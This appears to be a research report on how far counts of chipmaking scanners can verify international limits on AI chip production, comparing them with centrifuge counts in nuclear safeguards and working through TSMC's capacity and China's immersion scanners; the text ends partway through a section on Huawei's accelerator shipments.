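# Installed and Operating Capacity: What Counts of Chipmaking Tools Can Verify, Compared with Centrifuge Counts

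## What a count of chipmaking tools can and cannot show

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Every advanced chip goes through scanners many times, whether it ends up in a phone or in a data center. The most advanced kind, the EUV scanner, uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (nm), and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. An older kind, the immersion scanner, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm, with water between the lens and the wafer.

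Scanners are large, expensive and few, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would have states declare them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could use the floor area of a chip factory (a fab) or its number of lithography machines to bound the number of chips it can make. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical scheme in which fabs report both their chipmaking machines and their AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors check that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorized production.

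Confirming how many tools a fab has gives inspectors little information about what it produces. Suppose a fab declares 20 scanners, and inspectors find 20 with the right serial numbers. The declaration is correct, but the inspectors still do not know how many AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) the fab makes, because the scanners may be printing accelerators, printing phone chips or standing idle.

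### How a wafer becomes an accelerator

Fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production in a month. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from an AI policy think tank. The wafer moves between tools that add material and tools that remove it, and repeatedly returns to lithography. Each return is called an exposure pass. A coating machine covers the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light. The scanner then exposes it through a mask, which acts as a stencil of the circuit, and steps across the surface until it has covered the whole wafer.

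The newest AI chips use the 3 nm process. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that a wafer on this process needs about 70 layers of lithography, with about 20 printed by EUV scanners and the rest by older scanners.

After the last layer, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, and tests separate the working dies from the defective ones. To make an accelerator, a packaging plant has to join one or more working logic dies (Nvidia's B200 has two) with high-bandwidth memory, which comes from other fabs with their own scanners.

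### The nuclear counterpart

Most of the experience with counting production equipment comes from uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power plants need 3 to 5 percent, according to Centrus Energy's *Glossary*, and weapons need far more. A gas centrifuge raises the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in a rotor inside a vacuum casing. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 gather at the wall, and those containing uranium-235 gather nearer the center.

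A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators connect many in series and in parallel to form a cascade. The cascade takes in one stream of gas and puts out two, one enriched and one depleted. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* defines separative work as the effort required to split uranium of a given uranium-235 content into a richer and a poorer fraction. It is measured in separative work units (SWU). A centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year corresponds to a scanner's capacity in wafers per hour.

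The comparison between chipmaking tools and centrifuges weakens once the machines are running. A running centrifuge in an enrichment plant is enriching uranium, though the level of enrichment is an open question. A running scanner may be printing any product for which the fab has masks.

### Seven steps from tool to product

Between owning a scanner and having an accelerator lie several steps, and evidence for one step seldom carries over to the next.

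| Step | What has to be true | Evidence inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | The state has the scanner somewhere | The maker's sales records, export licenses, customs data |
| Installed | The scanner stands assembled in a fab | A site visit, serial numbers, the fab's floor plan |
| Able to run | It would expose wafers correctly if someone switched it on | Maintenance and qualification records, a test exposure |
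| Running | It is exposing wafers | Machine logs, pass counters, power use |
| Allocated to AI chips | The wafers carry an accelerator design | Masks, production orders, samples of part-finished wafers |
| Yielding good dies | The dies work | Test results for each batch |
| Packaged | Good dies have become accelerators | Packaging and memory delivery records, chip serial numbers |

A chipmaking tool can take months to install after a country acquires it. Intel says that one of ASML's newest EUV models arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Customs data could therefore show that a country has such a scanner half a year before the machine prints anything.

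Fabs already keep much of the evidence for the next two steps. The E10 standard from SEMI, the equipment industry's association, sorts all of a tool's time into six mutually exclusive states. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial data, lists them as production, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and nonscheduled time. A log in this form would show whether a scanner was printing, waiting for work, under repair or not scheduled to run.

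The summary figures that fabs derive from such logs are less reliable. In *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, a newsletter from the fab-software supplier INFICON, Jennifer Robinson gives four ways to calculate a tool's availability, all consistent with E10. They differ in whether engineers' experiments count as available time and whether nonscheduled hours stay in the total. The second choice matters most here because some fabs put tools into what Robinson calls a "soft idle" state, in which the tool is ready except for a requalification, and log the time as nonscheduled.

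If a fab schedules a scanner for only half the year and keeps it in working order for 90 percent of that time, the scanner's availability is 90 percent of scheduled hours but 45 percent of all hours. If an agreement asked for "availability" without specifying which hours to measure it against, a state could leave half of the scanner's capacity out of its report and still file an accurate number.

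Allocation is the hardest step to verify from the machine itself, since a scanner looks the same whatever it prints. Patel points out that Amazon has both its general-purpose Graviton processor and its Trainium AI chip made on the 3 nm process. Inspectors would have to look at masks, orders or wafers to tell them apart. Wasil and colleagues propose sampling chips midway through production to check that they contain agreed control mechanisms, and the same sample could reveal what the product is. Baker lists instruments on the production line and continuous monitoring at the fab's exits. A large part of the appeal of counting machines is that it keeps inspectors much further from trade secrets than these methods do.

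### The production ceiling

A count can still yield a number of chips that a fab cannot exceed. For one type of scanner and one product, the ceiling is:

**C = (S × R × T ÷ P) × D**

C is the largest number of dies the scanners could print in the period. S is the number of scanners, R is each scanner's rated wafers per hour, and T is the number of hours in the period (8,760 for a year). P is the number of exposure passes each finished wafer needs on that type of scanner, and D is the number of dies on a wafer. The formula divides by P because a scanner's rated "wafers per hour" are actually passes per hour. If a chip needs both EUV and immersion passes, each type of scanner gives its own value of C, and the lower value is the limit.

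In a hypothetical example, ten scanners each rated at 100 wafers an hour could make at most 8.76 million passes in a year. If each wafer needs 20 passes, the scanners could process at most 438,000 wafers, or about 26.3 million dies at 60 dies a wafer.

Actual output is lower:

**A = the smaller of (C × u × v × a × y ÷ k) and X**

A is the number of finished accelerators. Uptime, u, is the share of all hours in which the scanners can run. Utilization, v, is the share of the passes possible in those hours that the scanners actually make, so it falls when they wait for work or run below their rated speed. Allocation, a, is the share of passes that goes to AI chips, and yield, y, is the share of dies that work. Each accelerator contains k logic dies. X is the number of accelerators that the scarcest other input would allow.

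If the hypothetical fab has 90 percent uptime, 80 percent utilization, 25 percent allocation to AI dies and 70 percent yield, it produces about 3.3 million good AI dies. At two dies each, that is enough for 1.66 million accelerators, about an eighth of the ceiling of 13.1 million.

These factors all vary. In 2019 ASML put average EUV uptime at about 75 percent, or about 85 percent for customers who skipped its frequent updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime*. Patel's figure for 2026 is about 90 percent. A rise from 75 to 90 percent increases output by a fifth without changing the number of machines. Patel also assumes that an EUV scanner in use processes only about 75 wafers an hour, less than half the rating of recent models. On his figures, a gigawatt of AI chips takes about three and a half such scanners. This is a rough spoken estimate, but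 it suggests that a busy fab may run far below its maximum output.

The limit on accelerator output may lie outside the fab under inspection. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips need about three wafers of memory for every wafer of 3 nm logic, and a few years ago a packaging shortage held back AI chips. When memory or packaging is in shortest supply, good logic dies pile up in storage, so even a perfect record of what the scanners printed would overstate the number of finished accelerators.

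### When the ceiling is a true upper bound

The calculation gives a real maximum only if the declaration includes every scanner, no scanner runs faster than the assumed rate, and P is the fewest passes anyone could use to make the product.

Counting tools cannot show that the declaration is complete. Wasil and colleagues identify concealing manufacturing capability as the way to evade fab inspections, and the formula does not include a hidden fab. Sales records offer a cross-check, which works best for EUV scanners because only one company makes them. It works less well for lithography as a whole, where Tom's Hardware puts ASML's share at about 83 percent.

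A machine's rating in wafers per hour depends on the dose, the light energy that each square centimeter of the wafer receives. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, the product page for an older EUV model, lists at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules and at least 135 at another setting. For the next model, the NXE:3600D, Paul van Gerven of the trade magazine *Bits & Chips* gives 160 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules, but ASML (2023) demonstrated 185 at the same dose.

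Upgrades can raise the rate further without moving the scanner. The NXE:3800E began at 195 wafers an hour and can reach 230, an 18 percent gain. ASML reports carrying out a "significant number" of upgrades to this model at customers' sites in 2025. A cautious inspector would therefore set R to the highest rate that any available upgrade permits at the lowest dose the product tolerates.

The number of passes depends on the production recipe. According to Tom's Hardware, manufacturers at 7 nm may need up to 34 patterning steps with DUV scanners alone and nine with EUV. If inspectors take P from the recipe a fab uses today and its engineers later find a shorter one, the fab can exceed its calculated maximum. Die size raises a similar problem, because more dies fit on each wafer if they are smaller. A ceiling in wafers avoids that problem but doesn't specify how much computing power the wafers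 hold.

A fab can ship more wafers in a month than the formula allows if it starts the month with thousands that are nearly finished, because it has already made most of their passes. The ceiling for short periods therefore has to include this stock, much as estimates of how fast a state could make a bomb include the uranium it has already enriched.

### Compliance now and speed of breakout

The parties to an agreement that limits AI chips may need to know whether a state is within the limit today, and may also need to know how quickly it could exceed that limit. These two questions require different evidence.

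Compliance today depends mainly on operating capacity (what the tools now running can produce) and on allocation. Suppose the invented fab may make no more than 2 million accelerators a year. It makes 1.66 million, so it complies, but inspectors cannot confirm this by counting its scanners, because the count only establishes a ceiling of 13.1 million. If the limit were 15 million, the count would be enough, and inspectors would not need to see masks or production orders. A tool count can prove compliance by itself only when the ceiling is below the limit. Limits on dual-use fabs will rarely exceed the ceiling unless the agreement also restricts the number of scanners.

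Speed depends on installed capacity, which is what the tools in place could produce if all of them ran. The same fab could exceed the 2 million limit without adding a scanner, by raising the AI share of its passes from 25 to 31 percent. If it used every pass for AI chips, it could make about 6.6 million a year with the same scanners, provided that memory and packaging kept up.

Breakout time, the usual measure of speed in the nuclear field, is the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from its known plants and stocks. For Iran, analysts calculated it from the number of centrifuges, their capacity in SWU and the uranium in store. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), uses a narrower term, conversion time, for the step from nuclear material to the metal parts of a weapon. Its estimates range from 7–10 days for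 highly enriched uranium metal to 3–12 months for uranium enriched below 20 percent, assuming the facilities exist and the processes work. The IAEA uses these times to decide how soon its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

For chips, conversion time would mean the time needed to switch idle or differently used capacity to the restricted product, and it varies widely with the state of the tool. A soft-idle scanner needs only requalification, and Robinson describes fabs that bring such tools back for a few days to cover for another machine under maintenance. A scanner that prints phone chips needs masks for an accelerator, and the new wafers then have to go through hundreds of steps. A scanner in crates may take six months to bring into use. New buildings take longest, with Patel estimating two to three years to construct a fab.

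The IAEA similarly distinguishes between kinds of plants that are not operating. A shut-down facility still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly. A closed-down facility has stopped operating permanently, and its nuclear material has been removed. The agency treats a site as decommissioned only once it has determined that the essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable. A scanner without its light source or optics would be close to decommissioned. A soft-idle scanner resembles the shut-down plant, so an estimate of breakout speed has to include it at nearly full capacity even though it is not printing any wafers now.

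## Leading-edge fabs, where the same scanners print phone and AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its customers include Apple and Nvidia. Chipmakers label each generation of their process, or node, with a length in nanometers, although the label no longer matches any one feature of the chip. TSMC uses its 5 nm and 3 nm nodes to make both phone chips and AI accelerators. *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%* (Chen and Chen, 2025) reports that both nodes ran at full capacity in the third quarter of 2025 because of AI demand and a wave of smartphone launches.

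### What changes between a phone chip and an accelerator

TSMC uses the same process nodes for phone and AI chips. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* describes the 5 nm node as optimized for both smartphones and high-performance computing (HPC), a category that includes AI accelerators. TSMC's annual report describes A14, a node due in 2028, in similar terms. Some variants suit one market more than another. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* mentions N3X, a 3 nm version that tolerates higher voltages and suits fast processors. But the same variant can serve different products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* notes that Apple's A19 phone processor and M5 computer processor both use N3P, another 3 nm version.

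Engineers turn a finished chip design into a set of masks, one for each exposure pass, and a phone chip and an AI accelerator share no masks. To switch from one to the other, operators load different masks and a different job file into the scanner. The light source, optics, photoresist and most of the surrounding machines stay the same.

A scanner does about the same work per wafer whether it prints phone chips or AI chips, even though the dies differ greatly in size. A standard EUV scanner prints a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 mm², in one exposure. An AI accelerator die of 800 mm² nearly fills that field, while a mask for a 100 mm² phone chip can carry six to eight copies, depending on their shape. The scanner needs about the same number of exposures to cover a wafer in both cases, so pass counters, running hours and power use would look much the same.

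Phone and AI chips become easy to tell apart only after the wafer leaves the fab. AI accelerators get their high-bandwidth memory in advanced packaging such as TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) or Intel's competing EMIB-T, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* explains. Phone processors do not use high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore learn more about the product by visiting a packaging plant than by visiting the scanners.

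### What one EUV scanner could print in a year

ASML's NXE:3800E is a current EUV scanner for high-volume production. ASML rated it at 220 wafers an hour or more in a 2023 roadmap, and van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* gives over 220 at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter. ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, states the machine's speed at the same dose.

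The number of EUV passes for a 3 nm wafer is less certain. AnandTech, crediting China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis, gives up to 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first 3 nm process. Some of those layers need double patterning, which prints one layer in two exposures with two masks, so a wafer could need more than 25 passes. The later N3E version needs fewer. According to AnandTech's *TSMC*, an article on N3P, N3E drops some EUV layers and all EUV double patterning. Byrne's *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* says only that N3E has fewer double-patterned layers. Dylan Patel's estimate of about 20 EUV layers fits either account. A ceiling should use the lowest credible number of passes, so 20 is the better choice here.

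One scanner running at 220 passes an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year makes 1,927,200 passes. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for at most 96,360 wafers. These totals and all the die counts below are this report's own calculations.

Converting wafers to dies takes one more step, because a round wafer wastes area at its rim. For a 300 mm wafer, a common approximation is:

**D ≈ 70,686 ÷ area − 942 ÷ √(2 × area)**

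D is the number of whole dies per wafer, and the area is the area of one die in mm². The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the rim cuts off. A wafer holds about 640 phone dies of 100 mm² or 64 accelerator dies of 800 mm². An accelerator die is eight times as large as a phone die but takes the place of ten, because larger dies leave more of the wafer unused at the rim.

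| Share of wafers for accelerators | Phone dies a year | Accelerator dies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.7 million | 0 |
| 25% | 46.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 50% | 30.8 million | 3.1 million |
| 100% | 0 | 6.2 million |

Every row describes the same scanner running at the same speed. At two dies per accelerator, the last row equals about 3.1 million accelerators from one machine.

No real scanner gets near that ceiling. On Patel's figures of 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, the machine would finish about 29,600 wafers a year, or 31 percent of the ceiling. Defects reduce output further, especially for large dies. With an illustrative average of 0.1 randomly placed defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of the phone dies would have none, compared with only 45 percent of the accelerator dies. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off faulty blocks and selling the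 rest of the die. The ceiling ignores all this because yields improve and inspectors must allow for that.

Accelerator designers can also choose the 5 nm node, which needs up to 14 EUV layers according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. With 14 passes, the scanner's ceiling rises to about 137,700 wafers, or 8.8 million accelerator dies. Those dies would be less capable than 3 nm dies, because 3 nm fits up to 1.7 times as many logic transistors into the same area. At that density, the scanner could print about 19 percent more transistors at 3 nm than at 5 nm if 3 nm takes 20 passes, but about 5 percent fewer if it takes 25. An agreement that limits the number of dies would therefore need to use the 5 nm ceiling, while one that limits computing power might need the 3 nm ceiling.

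EUV scanners also cannot finish a wafer alone. Tom's Hardware rates the NXT:2100i, a recent immersion scanner, at 295 wafers an hour. If such machines printed all of the roughly 50 non-EUV layers in Patel's estimate, each machine could handle about 51,700 wafers a year, and a fab would need nearly two of them for every EUV scanner running at its ceiling. Simpler scanners print some of these layers, so this ratio is rough.

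### How far TSMC's output has moved towards AI

TSMC breaks down its revenue by platform, meaning the chip's use. High-performance computing (HPC) passed half of the total some time ago, and its share rose quickly in 2026. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), those for the second quarter of 2026 from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the latest from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

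| Quarter | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 53% | 35% |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 30% |
| Q4 2025 | 55% | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 68% | 21% |

The smartphone share of TSMC's revenue fell mainly because its other revenue grew, so the drop alone doesn't show that scanners moved from phones to AI. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, phone revenue barely changed, from about $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion, while HPC revenue grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion (own arithmetic) and total revenue grew by 41 percent. If TSMC raised its prices, which the revenue shares cannot show, the number of phone wafers may still have fallen somewhat.

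The shares also vary by season. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 19 percent on the previous quarter as iPhone 17 production ramped up, while HPC revenue hardly grew. An inspector comparing shares between two quarters could mistake the effect of a phone launch for a change in AI chip production.

Revenue share differs from wafer share partly because wafer prices differ between nodes. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm chips brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue and 5 nm chips 28 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Before 3 nm prices had settled, SemiAnalysis reported rumors that an N3E wafer costs about 35 percent more than a 5 nm wafer. If that ratio still held, TSMC would have sold about 13 percent fewer 3 nm wafers than 5 nm wafers while earning 18 percent more from them (own arithmetic).

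Packaging distorts the comparison further. TSMC's figures by node cover only wafer revenue, but its figures by platform cover net revenue, which includes packaging, testing and masks. Accelerators need far more packaging than phone chips. In the latest figures, HPC accounts for 68 percent of revenue and phones for 21 percent, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. If each HPC wafer brought in 1.5 times as much as a phone wafer once packaging is included, the ratio of wafers would be only 2.2 to 1.

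The platform figures also mix old and new nodes. Processes of 7 nm and below earned 79 percent of wafer revenue in the latest quarter, and the older ones earned the other 21 percent. Depending on how much of the older production was for HPC, its share of revenue on the advanced lines could lie anywhere between about 59 and 86 percent. (This treats wafer revenue and net revenue as the same base, so it is only approximate.)

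Even that range is for all of HPC, which includes not only AI chips but also chips for personal computers and networking equipment, and the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in data centers. When an analyst asked in July how demand for CPUs compared with demand for AI accelerators, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, declined to give a specific number but said the company works with customers to allocate wafers between the types of chip. TSMC therefore decides the allocation that inspectors would want to verify, but does not report it in its published accounts.

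Customers' orders would be imperfect evidence too. Wei told analysts that his customers' forecasts add up to more than he believes, so TSMC checks the progress of their data centers, down to buildings and racks, before it commits capacity. Inspectors who relied on forecasts alone could overestimate how many AI chips a fab would make.

### How long it takes to switch

How long a fab takes to convert from phone chips to AI chips depends on what it already has. Conversion is quickest on a line that already makes both, because managers only have to start more accelerator wafers and fewer phone wafers. They can make that decision in a day, but the first extra accelerators come out months later, because each wafer has to go through the whole process.

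Patel's estimate of about 70 lithography layers can be used to estimate the delay. Assuming each layer takes one to two days, including the steps between exposures and the waiting, a wafer spends 10 to 20 weeks in the fab. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2026, which is roughly consistent with a production time of months rather than weeks. The comparison is loose because the inventory figure combines part-finished wafers with raw materials and finished chips, and includes older nodes.

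A new product also requires mask making and qualification, in which the customer and the fab test that the chip works and that the line can make it reliably. An accelerator that another fab already makes on the same node would need a full set of masks and probably a trial batch, which takes 10 to 20 weeks to produce. A state in a hurry could skip the trial batch and accept more failures.

| Starting point | Work left to do | Time to first additional accelerators |
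|---|---|---|
| The line already makes the accelerator | Start more wafers, then package and test the dies | 3 to 6 months |
| The design exists for this node, but the fab has no masks | Make the masks, then start production without a trial batch | 4 to 8 months |
| The same, with a trial batch | Make the masks, run and test the trial, then start production | 7 to 15 months |

These are the report's own estimates, based on assumed times of one month for packaging and testing, one to two months for masks, and one to two months for testing a trial batch.

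Converting equipment between nodes takes more work. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to add 3 nm capacity, and it moves capacity flexibly among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. Wei did not say how long these conversions take, but TSMC's second fab in Arizona offers a rough comparison. The building was complete and TSMC was installing equipment, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张 2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. That leaves about nine to eleven months to equip the fab and start production. Converting a working line should usually take less time, since most of its machines are already in place.

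An inventory that lists scanners by node would go out of date quickly. A state could declare ten "5 nm scanners" and convert them to 3 nm without changing any of their serial numbers. The conversion would also reduce the maximum number of wafers the scanners could process by about 30 percent, because each wafer would need 20 EUV passes instead of 14.

New buildings take even longer. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it plans volume production in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. That is faster than the two to three years Patel gives for a new fab, though TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement.

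The delay inside the fab gives inspectors some warning. A half-finished phone wafer cannot become an accelerator wafer, because its first layers already contain the phone chip's transistors. A fab that switches to accelerators therefore has to start new wafers with different masks. On the assumptions above, inspectors who monitor masks or wafer starts could see the switch at least ten weeks before the first extra dies come out, whereas inspectors who only count shipped accelerators would not see it until the extra ones shipped.

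### How memory and packaging hold output down

In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's EMIB-T as extra capacity for those customers and also mentioned a shortage of chip testers.

The size of modern packages helps explain the shortage. TSMC is producing packages five times the size of a full scanner field and plans to reach nine and then fourteen times. Five fields cover about 4,290 mm², so by area alone a 300 mm packaging wafer holds at most 16 such packages. A logic wafer with 64 accelerator dies is enough for 32 accelerators at two dies each, so it would need at least two packaging wafers (own arithmetic), and more once wasted space at the wafer's edge is included.

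One EUV scanner running at its ceiling and printing only accelerators would process 96,360 logic wafers a year. Finishing those accelerators would also take about 289,000 memory wafers, at Patel's ratio of three memory wafers to one logic wafer, and at least 193,000 packaging wafers.

Suppose a state has this one scanner and annual capacity for 60,000 memory wafers and 30,000 packaging wafers. The scanner could print enough chips for 3.1 million accelerators a year, but there would be enough memory for only 640,000 and enough packaging for only 480,000. The state could therefore finish at most 480,000, less than a sixth of the number estimated from the scanner count alone. If it doubled its packaging capacity, it could finish up to 640,000, the most its memory supply allows.

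### Whether the scanner ceiling still matters

A defender of scanner counts can reply that shortages of memory and packaging are temporary, because states and companies can expand production of both. On this view, a ten-year agreement should be based on the input that is hardest to expand.

There is good evidence that scanners are that input. ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, has nearly sold out of them through 2027, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand will likely exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. Packaging has more than one supplier and costs less to expand. TSMC expects to spend 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget on advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined.

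The case for counting scanners is stronger because dies can be stored. A state short of packaging capacity could print accelerator dies for two years, then finish them all once a new packaging plant opened. Its output in that third year could far exceed what its scanners print in a year. Commercial firms have reason to avoid such stocks, and TSMC checks on data-center construction partly to keep its chips from ending up in inventory, but a state preparing to break an agreement might want them. Over the whole period, the number of accelerators still could not exceed the number of dies the scanners had printed, plus any earlier stock. A packaging limit would not cap the total in this way if the state could add capacity later.

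The reply works less well for compliance in a given year. In the example above, the state would have to expand packaging more than sixfold and memory nearly fivefold before the scanner's theoretical ceiling became the limit. The scanner's practical output would become the limit much sooner, because at Patel's working rate it prints enough dies for about 946,000 accelerators, before accounting for defects. The state could finish that many by doubling its packaging and increasing its memory by half. Inspectors therefore need the scanners' actual running rates, as well as their number, to know when scanners will become the bottleneck.

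The scanner ceiling is also less fixed than assumed in the reply. An NXE:3800E running at 195 wafers an hour with a 25-pass recipe had a ceiling of about 68,300 wafers a year. At 230 wafers an hour and 20 passes, its ceiling is about 100,700, or 47 percent higher (own arithmetic). Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's roadmap includes a successor rated at 260 wafers an hour or more, due in 2027 or 2028. TSMC has committed to using ASML's High NA scanners from 2030. These print features about 40 percent smaller than standard EUV machines do, which could reduce the number of passes. Inspectors would therefore have to recalculate the ceiling whenever a machine's speed or a fab's recipe changed.

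## How much China's immersion scanners could produce

TSMC prints the finest layers of its newest chips with EUV scanners. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy these machines because the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Since 2022, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, has instead made 7 nm-class chips with immersion scanners by exposing the finest layers several times. Its main customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI accelerators.

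Analysts have estimated both the number of immersion scanners China has imported and the number of AI chips Huawei obtains. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the scanners could in theory print hundreds of times as many AI dies as Huawei wants for 2026.

### The estimate of 343 scanners

Nicholas Brown, a former US export-control official, and Saif Khan, a former technology adviser at the White House and the Commerce Department, published their estimate in September 2026 for the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. According to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, an account of the report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. About 270 were of the NXT:1980i type, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were older.

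The 343 scanners belong to both logic and memory chipmakers. The figure is a running total of imports, and Brown and Khan did not subtract scanners that owners have since retired or sent abroad. They also left out scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China. If an agreement required China to declare every scanner on its territory, the total would therefore differ from 343 even if the estimate were exactly right.

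The yearly figures are harder to check than the total. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* calls the total plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly numbers from ASML's accounts. ASML reports selling 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025. China accounted for 41 percent of its system revenue in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, but those shares cover every type of machine it sells. If Brown and Khan's estimates are right, Chinese firms bought about 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025.

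A congressional investigation supports the 2024 figure. According to the defense news site Space War, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that 70 percent of ASML's immersion scanners went to China that year, up from 26 percent in 2022. Seventy percent of 2024's 129 scanners is about 90. But Brown and Khan may have started from the same share, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

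Nobody outside the fabs knows how many of these scanners are running. Tom's Hardware calls the number unclear, but other writers treat the imported machines as working. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that over 300 ASML systems are operating in China. *Lithography War* (2026), an essay by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, estimates that 350 are in operation.

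Some of the scanners are probably not yet installed on a production line. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. Just over half of the 343 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, which left little time to put many of them into production. ASML, however, attributes part of the surge to older orders that supply shortages had delayed.

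Scanners can also reach Chinese fabs without appearing in ASML's sales to China. Tom's Hardware notes that the NXT:1980Di, an early member of the NXT:1980i family, is easy to find secondhand. China has also begun to make its own machines, which an inspector relying on ASML's records would miss. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reports plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the first customers. Those 25 machines would add only 7 percent to the fleet, and bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian report, describes them as less productive than ASML's.

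### From scanners to wafers

In *The Lithography Loophole*, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (2026) estimated what one year's purchases could produce. They applied the 70 percent share to the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024, which gave about 90 machines for China. They put each machine's speed at 275 to 330 wafers an hour and its theoretical ceiling at 2.4 million exposure passes a year. They concluded that even with terrible yields, the 90 scanners could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts.

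The 2.4 million figure is a ceiling only for the slower machines. A scanner running all 8,760 hours of the year makes 2.41 million passes at 275 wafers an hour and 2.89 million, a fifth more, at 330. The difference matters for this fleet because the label NXT:1980i probably covers both the original NXT:1980Di and the faster NXT:1980Fi. ASML announced the NXT:1980Di in 2015 at 275 wafers an hour, according to *EUV Lithography System* (2015).

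The same figure is much too high as a forecast. ASML gives 4,600 wafers as the one-day record for the NXT:2000i, a more advanced immersion scanner. A machine running at 275 wafers an hour around the clock would process 6,600 a day. Even if a scanner matched the record every day, it would make only about 1.7 million passes a year.

Fedasiuk and Torres do not show how they convert passes into wafers, but their description of the process allows a reconstruction. They write that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that an immersion scanner has to print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If immersion scanners print 80 layers and 12 of them take four exposures each, a wafer needs 116 passes. Fabs can print the coarser layers on simpler machines, which reduces the number of immersion passes. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 34 patterning steps for 7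 nm without EUV, which is a reasonable low value for that number.

The table applies both recipes, assuming that every scanner prints nothing except accelerator dies of 800 mm², at 64 dies a wafer (own arithmetic).

| Scanners | Wafers an hour | Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers a year | Dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 275 | 116 | 1.9 million | 120 million |
| 90 | 275 | 34 | 6.4 million | 408 million |
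| 270 | 275 | 116 | 5.6 million | 359 million |
| 270 | 330 | 34 | 23 million | 1.47 billion |

The first two rows agree with "several million" wafers, so the claim is sound for what the scanners could do in theory. The last row is closest to a strict ceiling for the 270 NXT:1980i machines. Its figure is four times the one above it, although the number of scanners is the same. Most of that difference comes from the recipe, which inspectors cannot learn by counting machines.

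### How many AI chips Huawei obtains

Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators. They take the number from an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article, so it was a forecast, not a count of chips delivered.

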